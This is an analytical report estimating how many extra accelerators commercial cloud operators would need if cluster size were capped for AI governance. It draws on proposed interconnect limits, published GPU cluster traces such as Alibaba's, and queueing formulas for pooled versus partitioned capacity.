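# What a cap on cluster size would cost commercial cloud computing in idle and fragmented capacity

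## How AI clusters are built and what a cap would change

Commercial artificial intelligence runs on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). One accelerator is too small for most serious work, so operators wire many together. The largest cloud companies run hundreds of thousands of them, partly for their own products and partly for customers who rent by the hour.

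Since 2024, several researchers have proposed a cap on how many accelerators fast links may join into one group. This report calls that maximum K. Training a frontier model, one near the best in the world, takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, while answering a user's question takes perhaps a few dozen. If fast links connected only the accelerators within each small group, big training runs would become impractically slow, but most other work could continue.

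A cap would add some cost even to the work it permits. Cloud companies save money by running everything out of one pool, where one customer can use a machine that another leaves idle. If a cap splits the pool into groups, some of that sharing stops, and the operator needs extra machines to do the same permitted work. How many extra depends on K, on the mix of jobs, and to a surprising degree on what may still cross the boundaries between groups. The cost of idle machines should not include the loss of training runs that the cap rules out, because preventing those runs is the cap's purpose.

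### Chips, servers and switches

A node is one server, usually with eight accelerators inside. According to Dell, which builds them, each chip in a node of Nvidia H100s can send 450 gigabytes a second (GB/s) to the others over Nvidia's NVLink connections, while the network cards that connect the node to the rest of the cluster run at 400 gigabits a second. Eight bits make a byte, so each card carries 50 GB/s, a ninth as much.

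Engineers call the short, fast links in a cluster the scale-up network and the longer, slower ones the scale-out network. The scale-up network now extends beyond a single server. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), it reaches about one rack, or 72 to 144 GPUs, because copper wires can carry such fast signals only a short distance. Scale-out networks connect far more chips but give each one much less bandwidth.

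Switches connect servers beyond the rack. Juniper, a network equipment maker, describes a layout in which GPU 4 of every server in a group plugs into one switch, GPU 5 into another, and so on, so that GPUs in different servers are a single switch apart. If GPU 4 in one server has data for GPU 5 in the next, the data first moves to GPU 5 inside the sending server and then leaves through GPU 5's switch. More layers of switches connect the groups to each other. A cluster is the set of nodes that this equipment connects at high speed.

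A cap would restrict the network and leave the chips, power and cooling unchanged. Some values of K match units the hardware already comes in, such as a server of 8 accelerators or a common rack of 72. A cap of 128 would allow sixteen eight-GPU servers but only one full rack of 72, since two racks would exceed it. With one 400 Gb/s network card per accelerator, a group of 128 can send 6.4 terabytes a second to the rest of the data center. The strictest numerical proposal would limit the group to 125 kilobytes a second, about fifty million times less.

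### What training and inference send

Whether a job still works after a cut like that depends on how much data it has to move across the boundary. A model consists of parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at each step. A large run keeps many copies of the model, spreads each copy over dozens or hundreds of accelerators, and feeds each copy different data. At each step, every copy computes a gradient, a proposed adjustment to every parameter, and the copies must average their gradients before they go on. Each copy therefore sends and receives about as much data per step as the whole model takes up. This is why data-center chips have such fast links. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) compares 900 GB/s for the H100 (both directions together) with 64 GB/s for a high-end gaming card.

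*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates how much data copies of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, had to exchange during training. Meta trained it mostly with each copy spread across 128 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 810 GB, and a training step took 6.2 seconds, so each copy had to send roughly 131 GB/s and receive the same amount.

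Inference, the use of a finished model, needs far less bandwidth than training. The model receives and produces text as tokens, fragments of words that take about two bytes each, and copies of the model don't need to exchange data with each other. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 GPUs needs 85 KB/s for inference, about 1.5 million times less than for training. They scaled that figure up from a 16-GPU setup, which they call a major source of error, but the gap is so large that inference would still need far less bandwidth than training even if the estimate were badly off.

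Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes. Sending one and receiving one every ten seconds requires about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ bytes a second, which they round to $10^{11}$. For inference, they assumed a rack of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, for a total of 1.4 million bytes a second, or roughly $10^6$. On these figures, training needs about 100,000 times the bandwidth of inference. The gap is smaller than in the Llama case because they assumed much faster inference.

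The traffic described above runs between copies of a model. Within a single copy, inference needs fast links too. The parameters of Llama 405B take up 810 GB at two bytes each, and a server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, so the model does not fit on one server at that precision. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the best open models of 2024 needed at least about ten chips and ran more efficiently on larger groups, up to perhaps 128. A cap much below 128 chips would start to impair the inference it is meant to permit.

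Operators also separate online inference, where someone such as a chatbot user or a programmer is waiting for the output, from offline inference, which covers jobs such as labeling ten million documents by Thursday. A token takes up the same bandwidth in both cases. But online demand varies with the time of day, so operators have to keep headroom, which is capacity held free for the peaks. Offline work can wait, so they can run it when online demand is low.

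Some jobs fall between training and inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks, combines a lot of inference with a little conventional training. Researchers also use a lot of chip time for varied experiments. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left both reinforcement learning and experiments out of their tests. Most of the caps proposed so far would still allow small training runs that fit inside one group, so permitted work would include much more than running chatbots, though one design allows only inference.

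### One pool and one queue

Cloud companies use a program called a scheduler to assign jobs to chips. The scheduler keeps a record of every node and its free accelerators, along with a queue of jobs that each need a certain number of accelerators of a certain type. When enough are free, it starts the next job on them. For speed, it usually chooses nodes under the same switch when possible, but it can often use a free node at the far end of the building, so it treats thousands of nodes as a single pool of capacity.

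Large jobs complicate scheduling. A training job built for 64 accelerators cannot start with 50, so the scheduler holds it until all 64 are free at once, which is called gang scheduling. Meanwhile, the 50 may sit idle or run a small job that the scheduler can stop later. Stopping a low-priority job to make room for a more important one is called preemption. It works best in a large pool, where a low-priority job is nearly always running.

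Two different numbers describe how full such a fleet is, and people often confuse them. The allocation ratio is the share of accelerators that the scheduler has assigned to some job. Utilization is the share of computing capacity actually in use. A researcher who reserves a node for an afternoon of debugging has allocated eight accelerators and may be using almost none of their capacity. If unassigned accelerators do nothing, the two are related by

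$$\text{fleet utilization} = \text{allocation ratio} \times \text{average utilization of the assigned accelerators.}$$

If 900 of a fleet's 1,000 accelerators are assigned and run at an average of 40% of their capacity, the allocation ratio is 90% and the fleet's utilization is 36%. A cap most directly affects the allocation ratio because it can create fragmentation, which means that no waiting job can use the free accelerators because they are in the wrong places or in groups that are too small. Its effect on the utilization of assigned accelerators is less predictable and could be an increase or a decrease.

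### The proposals

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how it would work in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The manufacturer assembles a number of chips into a pod and authorizes each to connect only with the others in that pod. Links between pods are slow enough to make it difficult to combine pods for a large training run. The chips check for tampering, such as altered firmware or an extra chip on the network, and stop working if they find it. O'Gara and colleagues list the size of a pod and the speed of its outside links among the open questions, so the fixed set does not yet specify a value of K.

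They also describe a looser design, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and verifies another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. A chip can connect to only a limited number of others, and a regulator can raise or lower that limit, or a limit on total bandwidth, by sending an authorization. Nobody has built either version for this purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, points out that the restriction does not yet exist in a form that a government could enforce.

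Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network equipment, so that existing data centers can be retrofitted. Their example uses pods of 128 chips, with more than 400 Gb/s of bandwidth within each pod and 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction between the pod and the outside. They started from the 131 GB/s that Llama's training needs and assumed that better methods could send gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which would reduce the need to 13 MB/s. To slow even such a run about a hundredfold, they set the limit at 125 KB/s, only a little above the 85 KB/s that inference needs. They present these numbers as an illustration.

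The equipment would have a physical switch with a slow setting and a normal one, and inspectors and cameras would check its position. Operators would need the normal setting perhaps once every 48 hours, because loading Llama into a pod at the slow speed would take about 75 days.

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a working prototype with two nodes, each holding two A100s (an older Nvidia chip), joined by an ordinary 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Training two small language models across the nodes produced traffic of 2 to 3 GB/s, while text inference averaged about 10 KB/s. From these runs they settled on a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second between nodes, at which no training run that spanned the nodes could finish in a reasonable time. That is eight times looser than Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit a second.

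The prototype used four GPUs without NVLink, which the paper acknowledges is far from a commercial fleet. It is decent evidence that a bandwidth limit can be used to distinguish ordinary training from ordinary inference, but the paper did not measure idle capacity. The low cost it lists among the advantages is the cost of the monitoring software.

Image generation could still be a problem for cloud operators. In their test, one request every two seconds produced bursts of 700 KB/s. That is under 1 MB/s but more than five times 125 KB/s, and a pod of 128 accelerators would presumably handle far more requests than the test bed did. Scher and Thiergart anticipated trouble with images and video, and suggested that many pods might handle only text, with extra oversight for the other pods.

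Lucid Computing's 2026 design brief, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, allows a thousand times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart would, but is stricter about everything else. A pod is one rack of 72 GPUs with 1 Gb/s in each direction. A shared router assigns all incoming requests to pods at random, and pods cannot contact one another. Each pod does only inference. To search the web or run a program, the model emits a request, which software outside the pod carries out. The result returns through the router, quite possibly to a different pod. Lucid Computing concedes that this design would disrupt fine-tuning and interactive research, and has not yet built it.

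All these designs share a weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) states that a cap may quickly become ineffective as training methods come to need less communication between chips.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, sometimes comes up in the same discussions, but it is a different kind of rule, one that limits the total arithmetic that goes into a model. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring above $10^{22}$. Under Article V, according to the notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, countries would also have to declare and monitor every set of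 interconnected chips more powerful than 16 H100s and gather such sets into supervised facilities. This threshold comes from the training limits. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilization, which the notes call realistic but optimistic, need 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$.

So registration and monitoring begin at a cluster size of 16, and a data center with 100,000 linked accelerators could keep all its links. Ansari describes a precedent for such a threshold, a US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, that required cloud providers to report clusters above a certain computing power and network speed. The draft treaty would also let large data centers stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, which if anything favors pooling. Inspectors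 could still choose to impose a cap indirectly by limiting bandwidth, one of the methods in the 2024 verification report that Scher and colleagues cite on how to check what chips are doing. The treaty does not require such limits.

### Sealed, routed and reconfigurable partitions

A capped cluster is a group of at most K accelerators whose fast network stops at the group's boundary. For the same K, the rules on how an operator may use capped clusters can vary. In a sealed partition, each capped cluster serves only its own fixed set of jobs and customers. In a routed partition, the operator may send a job or a user's request to any capped cluster, as long as it runs within one. A reconfigurable partition is a routed partition whose boundaries the operator can redraw under supervision.

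With K set at 128, a fleet of 1,024 accelerators is divided into eight capped clusters. If a customer's job needs 64 accelerators and their usual cluster is full while another has 64 free, the job waits under a sealed partition but starts immediately under a routed one.

Suppose instead that every cluster has 96 accelerators busy with three jobs of 32 each, and 32 free. The fleet has 256 idle accelerators, four times what the job needs, but the job cannot start under a routed partition. Under a reconfigurable partition, the operator can make room for it by reassigning one running 32-accelerator job, along with its nodes, from cluster A to cluster B and assigning B's 32 free accelerators to A. Nothing moves physically and neither cluster exceeds 128 accelerators, yet A now has 64 free. This assumes that the equipment can redraw a boundary without interrupting the jobs on either side.

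| Proposal | Size of group | Limit on outside links | Partition it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set (Kulp and colleagues) | Left open | Very low, no figure | Routed, with permanent boundaries |
| Adjustable cap (O'Gara and colleagues) | Set by a regulator | Set by a regulator | Reconfigurable, if approval comes quickly |
| Scher and Thiergart | About 128 | 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) | Routed; reconfigurable with inspectors present |
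| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | One node in the test | 1 MB/s | Routed |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | Routed, at random, for inference only |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | No cap | None | None |

The last column is mostly inference, because the proposals concern what a pod can do in a training run and contain little about scheduling. With a fixed set, an operator can still send any customer's request to any pod but can't change the set's membership. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether even a broken chip can be replaced securely. Their adjustable cap would permit changes, but if a regulator took a week to approve each one, the result would in practice be a routed partition.

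No proposal in the table requires a sealed partition, but several could have nearly the same effect. A pod that may load new models only every 48 hours can serve only the models it already holds between loads, however freely the router distributes requests. Text-only pods cannot take image requests when demand for images jumps. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tailoring each pod's limits to the activity its operator has declared, which would make it harder to reassign the pod at short notice. Random routing has a similar effect, because a router that picks pods at random needs every pod behind it to hold the same model, so an operator with twenty models would need twenty separate groups of pods.

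## Choosing a measure and describing the workload

An operator facing any of these partitions would want a single number for how much capacity it would lose. Average utilization, or how busy the accelerators are, is a bad guide to how much capacity a fleet has to spare. The drop in utilization after the cap would therefore be a poor measure of the loss, even though it would be easy to get because operators already track utilization.

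Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in fall 2024 and found that jobs used 29% of its computing capacity. Waiting jobs could not use the rest, because running jobs had reserved whole GPUs and were barely using them. The median job that needed several GPUs waited two days to start, and even the median single-GPU job waited nearly two hours. The 29% figure alone would therefore overstate how much capacity was available to new jobs.

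Google researchers had made the same complaint about ordinary servers. In *Evaluating job packing in warehouse-scale computing*, Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes took a cluster with 68% of its processor capacity allocated to jobs and counted how many small extra tasks, each a twentieth the size of a typical machine, would fit in the gaps. Those tasks raised the allocation to only about 80%. The remaining fifth was in pieces too small to use or on machines that had run out of memory. Average utilization also ignores the need for headroom, and it is the same for any two schedulers that place all the jobs, however well they pack them.

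A cap could therefore do real damage without changing average utilization. Suppose an operator keeps the same fleet, and every permitted job still runs eventually. The month's total work stays the same, so average utilization does too, and the damage consists entirely of longer waits. If the operator then fills the new gaps with cheap low-priority jobs, utilization rises.

### Counting extra machines

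The better question is the one that Verma and colleagues attribute to capacity planners: how many machines does this workload need? Let $N_0$ be the smallest uncapped fleet that can run the permitted work with acceptable waiting times, and $N_K$ the smallest fleet that can run the same work, with the same waiting times, in capped clusters of at most $K$ accelerators. The cost of the cap is

$$c(K) = \frac{N_K}{N_0} - 1.$$

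If the permitted work needs 10,000 accelerators in one pool and 10,600 in capped clusters, the cap increases the number of accelerators needed by 6%. If the pooled fleet ran at 40% utilization, the capped fleet would run at 37.7%, because it does the same work with more accelerators. Someone who looked only at utilization would report a loss of 2.3 percentage points.

Both fleets in the formula are the smallest that can run the work, because a real fleet usually has some slack, and a cap that uses up that slack has a cost even if the operator buys nothing that year. Google's method for finding the smallest fleet is to shrink a simulated cluster until the work no longer fits. Both fleets also run only work that the cap permits. If the cap rules out training runs that were using 1,500 of an operator's accelerators, the freed machines do not count as a saving against the cost.

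"The same waiting times" also needs a careful definition, because a cap mostly delays jobs close to size $K$, and these are so few that an average over millions of small jobs would hardly change. Researchers often use bounded slowdown, which divides a job's total time, including the wait, by its running time, with a floor so that very short jobs don't dominate. Goponenko, Lamar and colleagues warn in *Metrics for Packing Efficiency and Fairness of HPC Cluster Batch Job Scheduling* that such popular measures correlate poorly with a scheduler's overall goals. Setting a target for each job size and priority is safer. At Alibaba, for example, 90% of high-priority tasks start within 101 seconds. A capped fleet would have to match existing waits for requests of 64 GPUs as well as for requests of one.

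### Alibaba's fleet

The number of machines a workload needs depends on its mix of jobs, and the best public record of a large commercial workload comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a six-month record, or trace, of a fleet that 81 Alibaba departments share. The trace covers 14 million jobs on 155,410 GPUs in 37,707 nodes. For each job, it lists the number and type of GPUs requested, the priority, the wait, the running time and how busy the GPUs were. The paper compares it with two older public traces, from 2020 and 2023, which cover 6,742 and 4,704 GPUs.

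The trace leaves out the pretraining of the largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters. An analyst estimating how much capacity a cap would leave idle or fragmented would have to remove those runs anyway, so their absence is closer to a convenience here, though it would be a serious gap for most other purposes.

A chart in the paper divides the workload into 54.6% online inference, 21.6% offline inference, 19.5% training, 3.4% development and 1.0% other. The chart gives no unit, which matters a great deal because these could be shares of jobs or of GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU assigned for one hour. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, counted execution records, one for each piece of a job that runs, and got a very different mix of 79.7% offline inference, 12.3% online inference and 7.4% training.

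The chart's percentages are almost certainly shares of GPU-hours rather than of execution records. Nearly all offline inference at Alibaba is low-priority, and almost nothing else is, so the chart implies that low-priority work makes up about 23% of the total. High-priority jobs alone occupy 68% of the fleet's GPUs, and adding low-priority jobs brings the allocation ratio to 93%, so low-priority jobs hold about 27% of the assigned GPUs. The chart's 23% is close to that share and far from the 83% of execution records that are low-priority.

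The median job requests 2 GPUs and the mean is 11, so a few jobs are probably very large. The largest used more than 2,000 GPUs at once and consumed over 800,000 GPU-hours.

This fleet differs in some ways from that of, say, a company that mainly sells access to a frontier chatbot. About 70% of the GPU-hours in online inference go to older kinds of neural network, such as those that recommend products. Among the Qwen language models that Alibaba served in one month, those with under 30 billion parameters took 61% of the GPU-hours and those with over 100 billion took 4%. At two bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model fits in the memory of a single 96-gigabyte GPU. A cap of 128, or even of 8, would hardly affect most of this inference, though very large models need bigger groups of GPUs.

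The fleet is also divided by GPU model. It has about a dozen models from several vendors, and over 99% of jobs require a particular one, so a job that specifies an Nvidia A100 cannot use an idle GPU of another model. Estimates of $N_0$ should start from the sharing that actually happens. Comparing a capped fleet with a single pool of 155,410 interchangeable GPUs would attribute existing divisions to the cap.

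### GPU-hours in jobs larger than the cap

The next thing to find out is how much of the workload a given cap touches at all. Suppose job $i$ uses $g_i$ accelerators for $t_i$ hours. The share of GPU-hours in jobs larger than $K$ is

$$S(K) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,g_i > K} g_i t_i}{\sum_i g_i t_i}.$$

Counting jobs instead can be wildly misleading, because a large job uses many accelerators and often runs for a long time too. Here is a made-up cluster with 1,000 jobs:

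| Size of job | Number of jobs | Hours each | GPU-hours | Share of jobs | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 900 | 2 | 1,800 | 90% | 6.7% |
| 8 GPUs | 90 | 10 | 7,200 | 9% | 26.7% |
| 256 GPUs | 10 | 7 | 17,920 | 1% | 66.6% |

With $K = 128$, the cap affects 1% of the jobs and two thirds of the work.

Real research clusters look much like this. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analyzed 11 months of work on two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s. More than 90% of jobs were smaller than one server, but they used less than 10% of the GPU time. Jobs of 256 GPUs or more used over 66% of the GPU time on one cluster and 52% on the other. Jobs of 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of jobs but used 12% of the GPU resources.

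The Acme trace, from a cluster used to develop language models, has a median request of 1 GPU and a mean of 5. Li and colleagues explain that short evaluation jobs make up 93% of the total but use few resources. On the university cluster, 95% of jobs requested a single GPU, and the other 5% took a disproportionate share of the GPU time.

Alibaba's published request sizes are per job, so they do not give $S(K)$, but Meta's figures allow a rough guess. If Alibaba's training had the same size distribution as Meta's research, jobs of 256 GPUs or more would account for 52% to 66% of the 19.5% of GPU-hours that goes to training, or 10% to 13% of the total. This is more likely to be too high than too low, because the Alibaba trace excludes the biggest training runs and includes a lot of fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model and usually takes fewer chips.

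An analyst should be able to do better with the trace itself, which is public, but there are two obstacles. The first is missing job identifiers. Zhang and Liao found that the field identifying the job is empty in 89% of the execution records they used, so an analyst can't just add up the pieces of each job from that table.

For this purpose, $g_i$ should be the largest group of GPUs within a job that needs fast links, but neither of the available counts measures that. An online service with 256 GPUs might consist of 32 independent copies of a model on 8 GPUs each, all of which could run under a cap of 8. Counting by job would wrongly put the whole service above the cap. Only 0.73% of execution records request more than 8 GPUs, but counting by record can miss large training runs. A run on 256 GPUs may appear as 32 records of 8, even though its pieces have to exchange gradients. A reasonable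 compromise is to use the job's total for training and the size of one copy for inference.

The size of one copy of a model depends on which GPUs are counted as part of it. Alibaba increasingly serves language models by using some GPUs to process the prompt and others to generate the answer, with a large amount of intermediate data passing between them. The average number of GPUs used this way per day rose from 1,041 to 3,841 during the trace. GPUs that exchange this data would need to share a capped cluster, so they count as part of the same copy here.

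### Which large jobs count as a cost

Jobs above the cap should not all be counted the same way, because some are the training runs that the cap is meant to stop. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run that used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. A cap of 128 would stop this run, so it counts toward neither $N_0$ nor $N_K$.

The same model then went through about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 GPUs. Between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs did inference for each one that did training, so training used roughly 1,600 to 2,100 GPUs. The inference could be split among many small clusters if they received updated parameters often enough. But the training part alone is more than ten times a cap of 128 GPUs, so this campaign belongs in the same category as the pretraining.

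Other jobs can shrink. A fine-tuning job that takes 10 hours on 256 GPUs could run on 128 in about 20, using about the same number of GPU-hours, provided that the model fits. Changing a job's size is established practice. The Pollux scheduler chooses the number of GPUs for each job according to how much useful progress the job would make, and the Beam team resized its training group across five configurations without losing the run's state. Shrunk jobs stay in the workload on both sides of the comparison. But extra machines cannot make up for the delay, because a job on half the GPUs takes about twice as long even if it starts at once. The estimate should list that delay separately, because $c(K)$ does not include it.

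The remaining case is permitted work that the operator loses. Suppose a shop retrains its recommendation model every night on 512 GPUs in six hours. On 128 GPUs it would take 24 hours, and the shop would open each morning with yesterday's model. A cap isn't meant to stop this work, and buying more machines wouldn't help. The loss is a real cost of the cap, best measured by the value of the lost work rather than by a number of accelerators.

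So for a given $K$, the GPU-hours divide as

$$H = H_{\text{fits}} + H_{\text{shrinks}} + H_{\text{stopped}} + H_{\text{lost}},$$

and $c(K)$ applies to the first two terms. If a fleet's work is 88% fitting, 4% shrinkable, 7% stopped and 1% lost, a cost of 6% means 6% more machines than it takes to run the 92%.

Deciding which large jobs count as frontier training is partly political, because operators will be tempted to describe everything above the cap as ordinary business, and advocates of the cap to describe it all as frontier training. Alibaba's largest job is hard to classify because Li and colleagues describe it only as a generative AI job on high-end GPUs. If it was training on Nvidia H20s, which can do 148 trillion operations a second, and ran at half that speed, 800,000 GPU-hours comes to about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Under the draft treaty described earlier, such a run would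 be monitored but not prohibited. On H800s, which are nearly seven times as fast, the total would exceed the treaty's limit of $10^{24}$. If the job was offline inference, it could have been spread over sixteen clusters of 128 with little or no loss.

### Assigned accelerators that do little work

Nearly every GPU at Alibaba is allocated to a job, but the median utilization of the GPUs' processing units across all of its online inference is 6%. Someone might conclude that a cap would do little harm, since so much computing power already goes unused.

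Other jobs can't easily use this idle capacity. When generative models answer users, they typically fill 94% of a GPU's memory while using 5% of its processing units, which leaves too little memory for a second model of any significant size. Older neural networks leave plenty of memory free, but putting two jobs on one GPU can slow both down, and few of Alibaba's users are willing to risk it with a live service. A cap doesn't cause this waste or help recover it. Better sharing software might recover far more capacity than a cap would waste, but it would also help a pooled fleet, so its effect should be included in both $N_0$ and $N_K$.

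Reported utilization also depends on the measuring tool, so two operators with the same workload could report very different figures. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that Nvidia's standard monitoring command can report an A100 as 100% busy when only one of its 108 processing units is running.

In October 2026, Zhang and Liao reported that 52.7% of the execution records in the Alibaba trace never became ready. A job is ready when it has its GPUs, has downloaded and started its software, and can begin computing. In all but one of about 40 million records, the machine had enough GPUs for the request. If these jobs held GPUs without ever starting, crowding was not the reason, and the resulting idle capacity could not be blamed on a cap.

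The figure counts records, not capacity, so it does not mean that half of Alibaba's capacity is wasted. Most records are small and short, with 78% requesting exactly one GPU and a median duration of 25 minutes. Training becomes ready 92% of the time and offline inference only 42%, but offline inference makes up a far larger share of records than of GPU-hours. The share of GPU-hours lost is therefore probably well below half, though the paper gives no measured figure. Its finding that jobs that never became ready held 43.6% of GPUs comes from a simulation, mostly of overloaded clusters, that admitted jobs in order of arrival.

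A cap could still make the problem worse. Getting ready includes downloading a job's software, and a 10-gigabyte package would take 22 hours to enter a cluster at Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s. Each cluster would have to hold copies of everything its operators might need.

Zhang and Liao also concluded that capacity was sufficient overall, but they relied on incomplete execution records, in which the GPU-hours add up to only 43% of what the fleet could supply. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, a separate analysis by Meiyi Li of Louisiana State University (2026), found that these records match only 58.8% of the GPU-hours in the full trace, and that coverage rose sharply around day 108 of 185. In the last 75 days, when coverage was essentially complete, jobs held 252 million GPU-hours. A fleet of 155,410 GPUs can supply at most 280 million in that time, so about 90% or more of it was assigned,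 in line with the 93% that Alibaba's own team reports. If more than half the fleet had been free, a cap might have cost Alibaba nothing for years. With so few GPUs unassigned, Alibaba would have had to buy more, let the queues grow, or turn away some of the low-priority jobs that fill the last quarter of the fleet.

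## Estimating the headroom lost when demand is no longer pooled

Even a fleet as full as Alibaba's needs headroom, because urgent jobs arrive at an uneven rate. Low-priority jobs can use that headroom between peaks, but the operator still has to buy the machines. The number of machines it needs for headroom depends on how many customers share them, and a cap on cluster size can change how many do.

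### Why a shared pool needs less

Suppose a customer uses 9 nodes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so that demand is usually between 6 and 12. A sealed cluster for this customer with two standard deviations of headroom needs 15 nodes. A hundred such customers, each in their own sealed cluster, need 1,500 nodes, of which 600 are headroom.

If all hundred customers share one pool and their demands are independent, one customer's busy hour often coincides with another's quiet one, so the fluctuations partly cancel. The variances of independent demands add, so the total has a variance of 900 and a standard deviation of 30 nodes, only ten times that of a single customer. Two standard deviations of headroom are then 60 nodes instead of 600.

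When jobs arrive at random and each takes one node, the variance of demand equals its average, as in this example. That leads to the square-root rule:

$$\text{capacity} = R + \beta\sqrt{R}.$$

Here $R$ is the average number of nodes in demand, which equals the rate at which jobs arrive times their average running time. If 250 jobs arrive per hour and run for five hours each, $R$ is 1,250. The operator chooses $\beta$, the number of standard deviations of headroom, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer jobs wait. This headroom covers only swings in demand, so spare nodes for breakdowns are additional.

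### The cost of sealed clusters

With $\beta = 2$, a pool with an average demand of 1,250 nodes needs $1{,}250 + 2\sqrt{1{,}250}$, or about 1,321 nodes. Under a cap of 128 accelerators, each cluster has 16 nodes. The average demand $R$ that a sealed cluster can carry satisfies $R + 2\sqrt{R} = 16$, which gives $\sqrt{R} = \sqrt{17} - 1$, so $R$ is about 9.75 nodes. The other 6.25 have to stay free on average. Carrying all 1,250 nodes of demand therefore takes about 2,050 nodes, about 55% more than the pool needs.

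The square-root rule is rough for a group as small as 16. The exact answer comes from Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges a century ago. With $c$ nodes and an average demand of $R$, the probability that a new job has to wait is

$$C(c,R) = \frac{\dfrac{R^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-R}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{R^k}{k!} + \dfrac{R^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-R}}.$$

The formula assumes random arrivals, a single queue, and running times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones.

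In the pool of 1,321 nodes, 2.8% of jobs wait. In a 16-node cluster with an average demand of 9.75, 4.7% do, so the rule gave the sealed customers slightly worse service. To bring their share down to 2.8%, the operator has to lower each cluster's load to about 9.13 nodes. The fleet then grows to about 2,190 nodes, or 66% more than the pool. The same calculation for other caps gives:

| Cap (accelerators) | Nodes per cluster | Fleet by the square-root rule | Extra | Fleet by Erlang's formula | Extra |
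|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 2,500 | 89% | 2,890 | 119% |
| 128 | 16 | 2,050 | 55% | 2,190 | 66% |
| 256 | 32 | 1,780 | 35% | 1,830 | 39% |
| 512 | 64 | 1,600 | 21% | 1,630 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 128 | 1,490 | 13% | 1,500 | 14% |

These figures depend on what "the same waiting times" means. Jobs that have to wait also wait longer in a small cluster, because nodes come free less often. Their average wait is the running time divided by $c - R$. For five-hour jobs, that is about 4 minutes in the pool and 48 minutes in a 16-node cluster with a load of 9.75. Matching the pool's average wait over all jobs would take about 2,770 nodes, more than twice as many as the pool has. But that average is seven seconds, and probably no one with five-hour jobs would pay to match it.

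Sealed clusters need even more spare capacity when jobs are larger. If every job takes four nodes, the variance of demand is four times as high and the operator needs twice the headroom for the same average demand. By the square-root rule, the pool needs about 1,390 nodes and the sealed clusters about 3,270, which is 135% more. Jobs that arrive in bursts have a similar effect, and inference can be very bursty. *C2CServe* (2026) analyzes a three-week record of 89 models at Alibaba, in which the median active model was idle in 96% of the hours observed.

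On the other hand, a real uncapped fleet is seldom one pool. If the 1,250 nodes of demand were already divided equally among a dozen chip models that were not interchangeable, the uncapped operator would need about 1,495 nodes. By the square-root rule, sealed clusters would then need 37% more nodes than the uncapped fleet, rather than 55% more.

### When demands rise together

Customers are not fully independent either. Programmers in one country start work at about the same time, and a popular new product can push up many customers' traffic at once. Suppose there are $n$ equal demands, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they rise and fall in step. Their total has variance $n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Kept separately, $\beta$ standard deviations of headroom for each would add up to $n\beta\sigma$.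 Dividing the pool's headroom by that sum gives

$$\frac{\text{pooled headroom}}{\text{separate headroom}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

The ratio of pooled to separate headroom is $1/\sqrt{n}$ when customers' demands are uncorrelated, so it keeps shrinking as more customers join. If demands have a positive correlation $\rho$, the ratio cannot fall below $\sqrt{\rho}$, however many join. At a correlation of 0.3, even a very large pool needs 55% of the headroom that customers would need separately.

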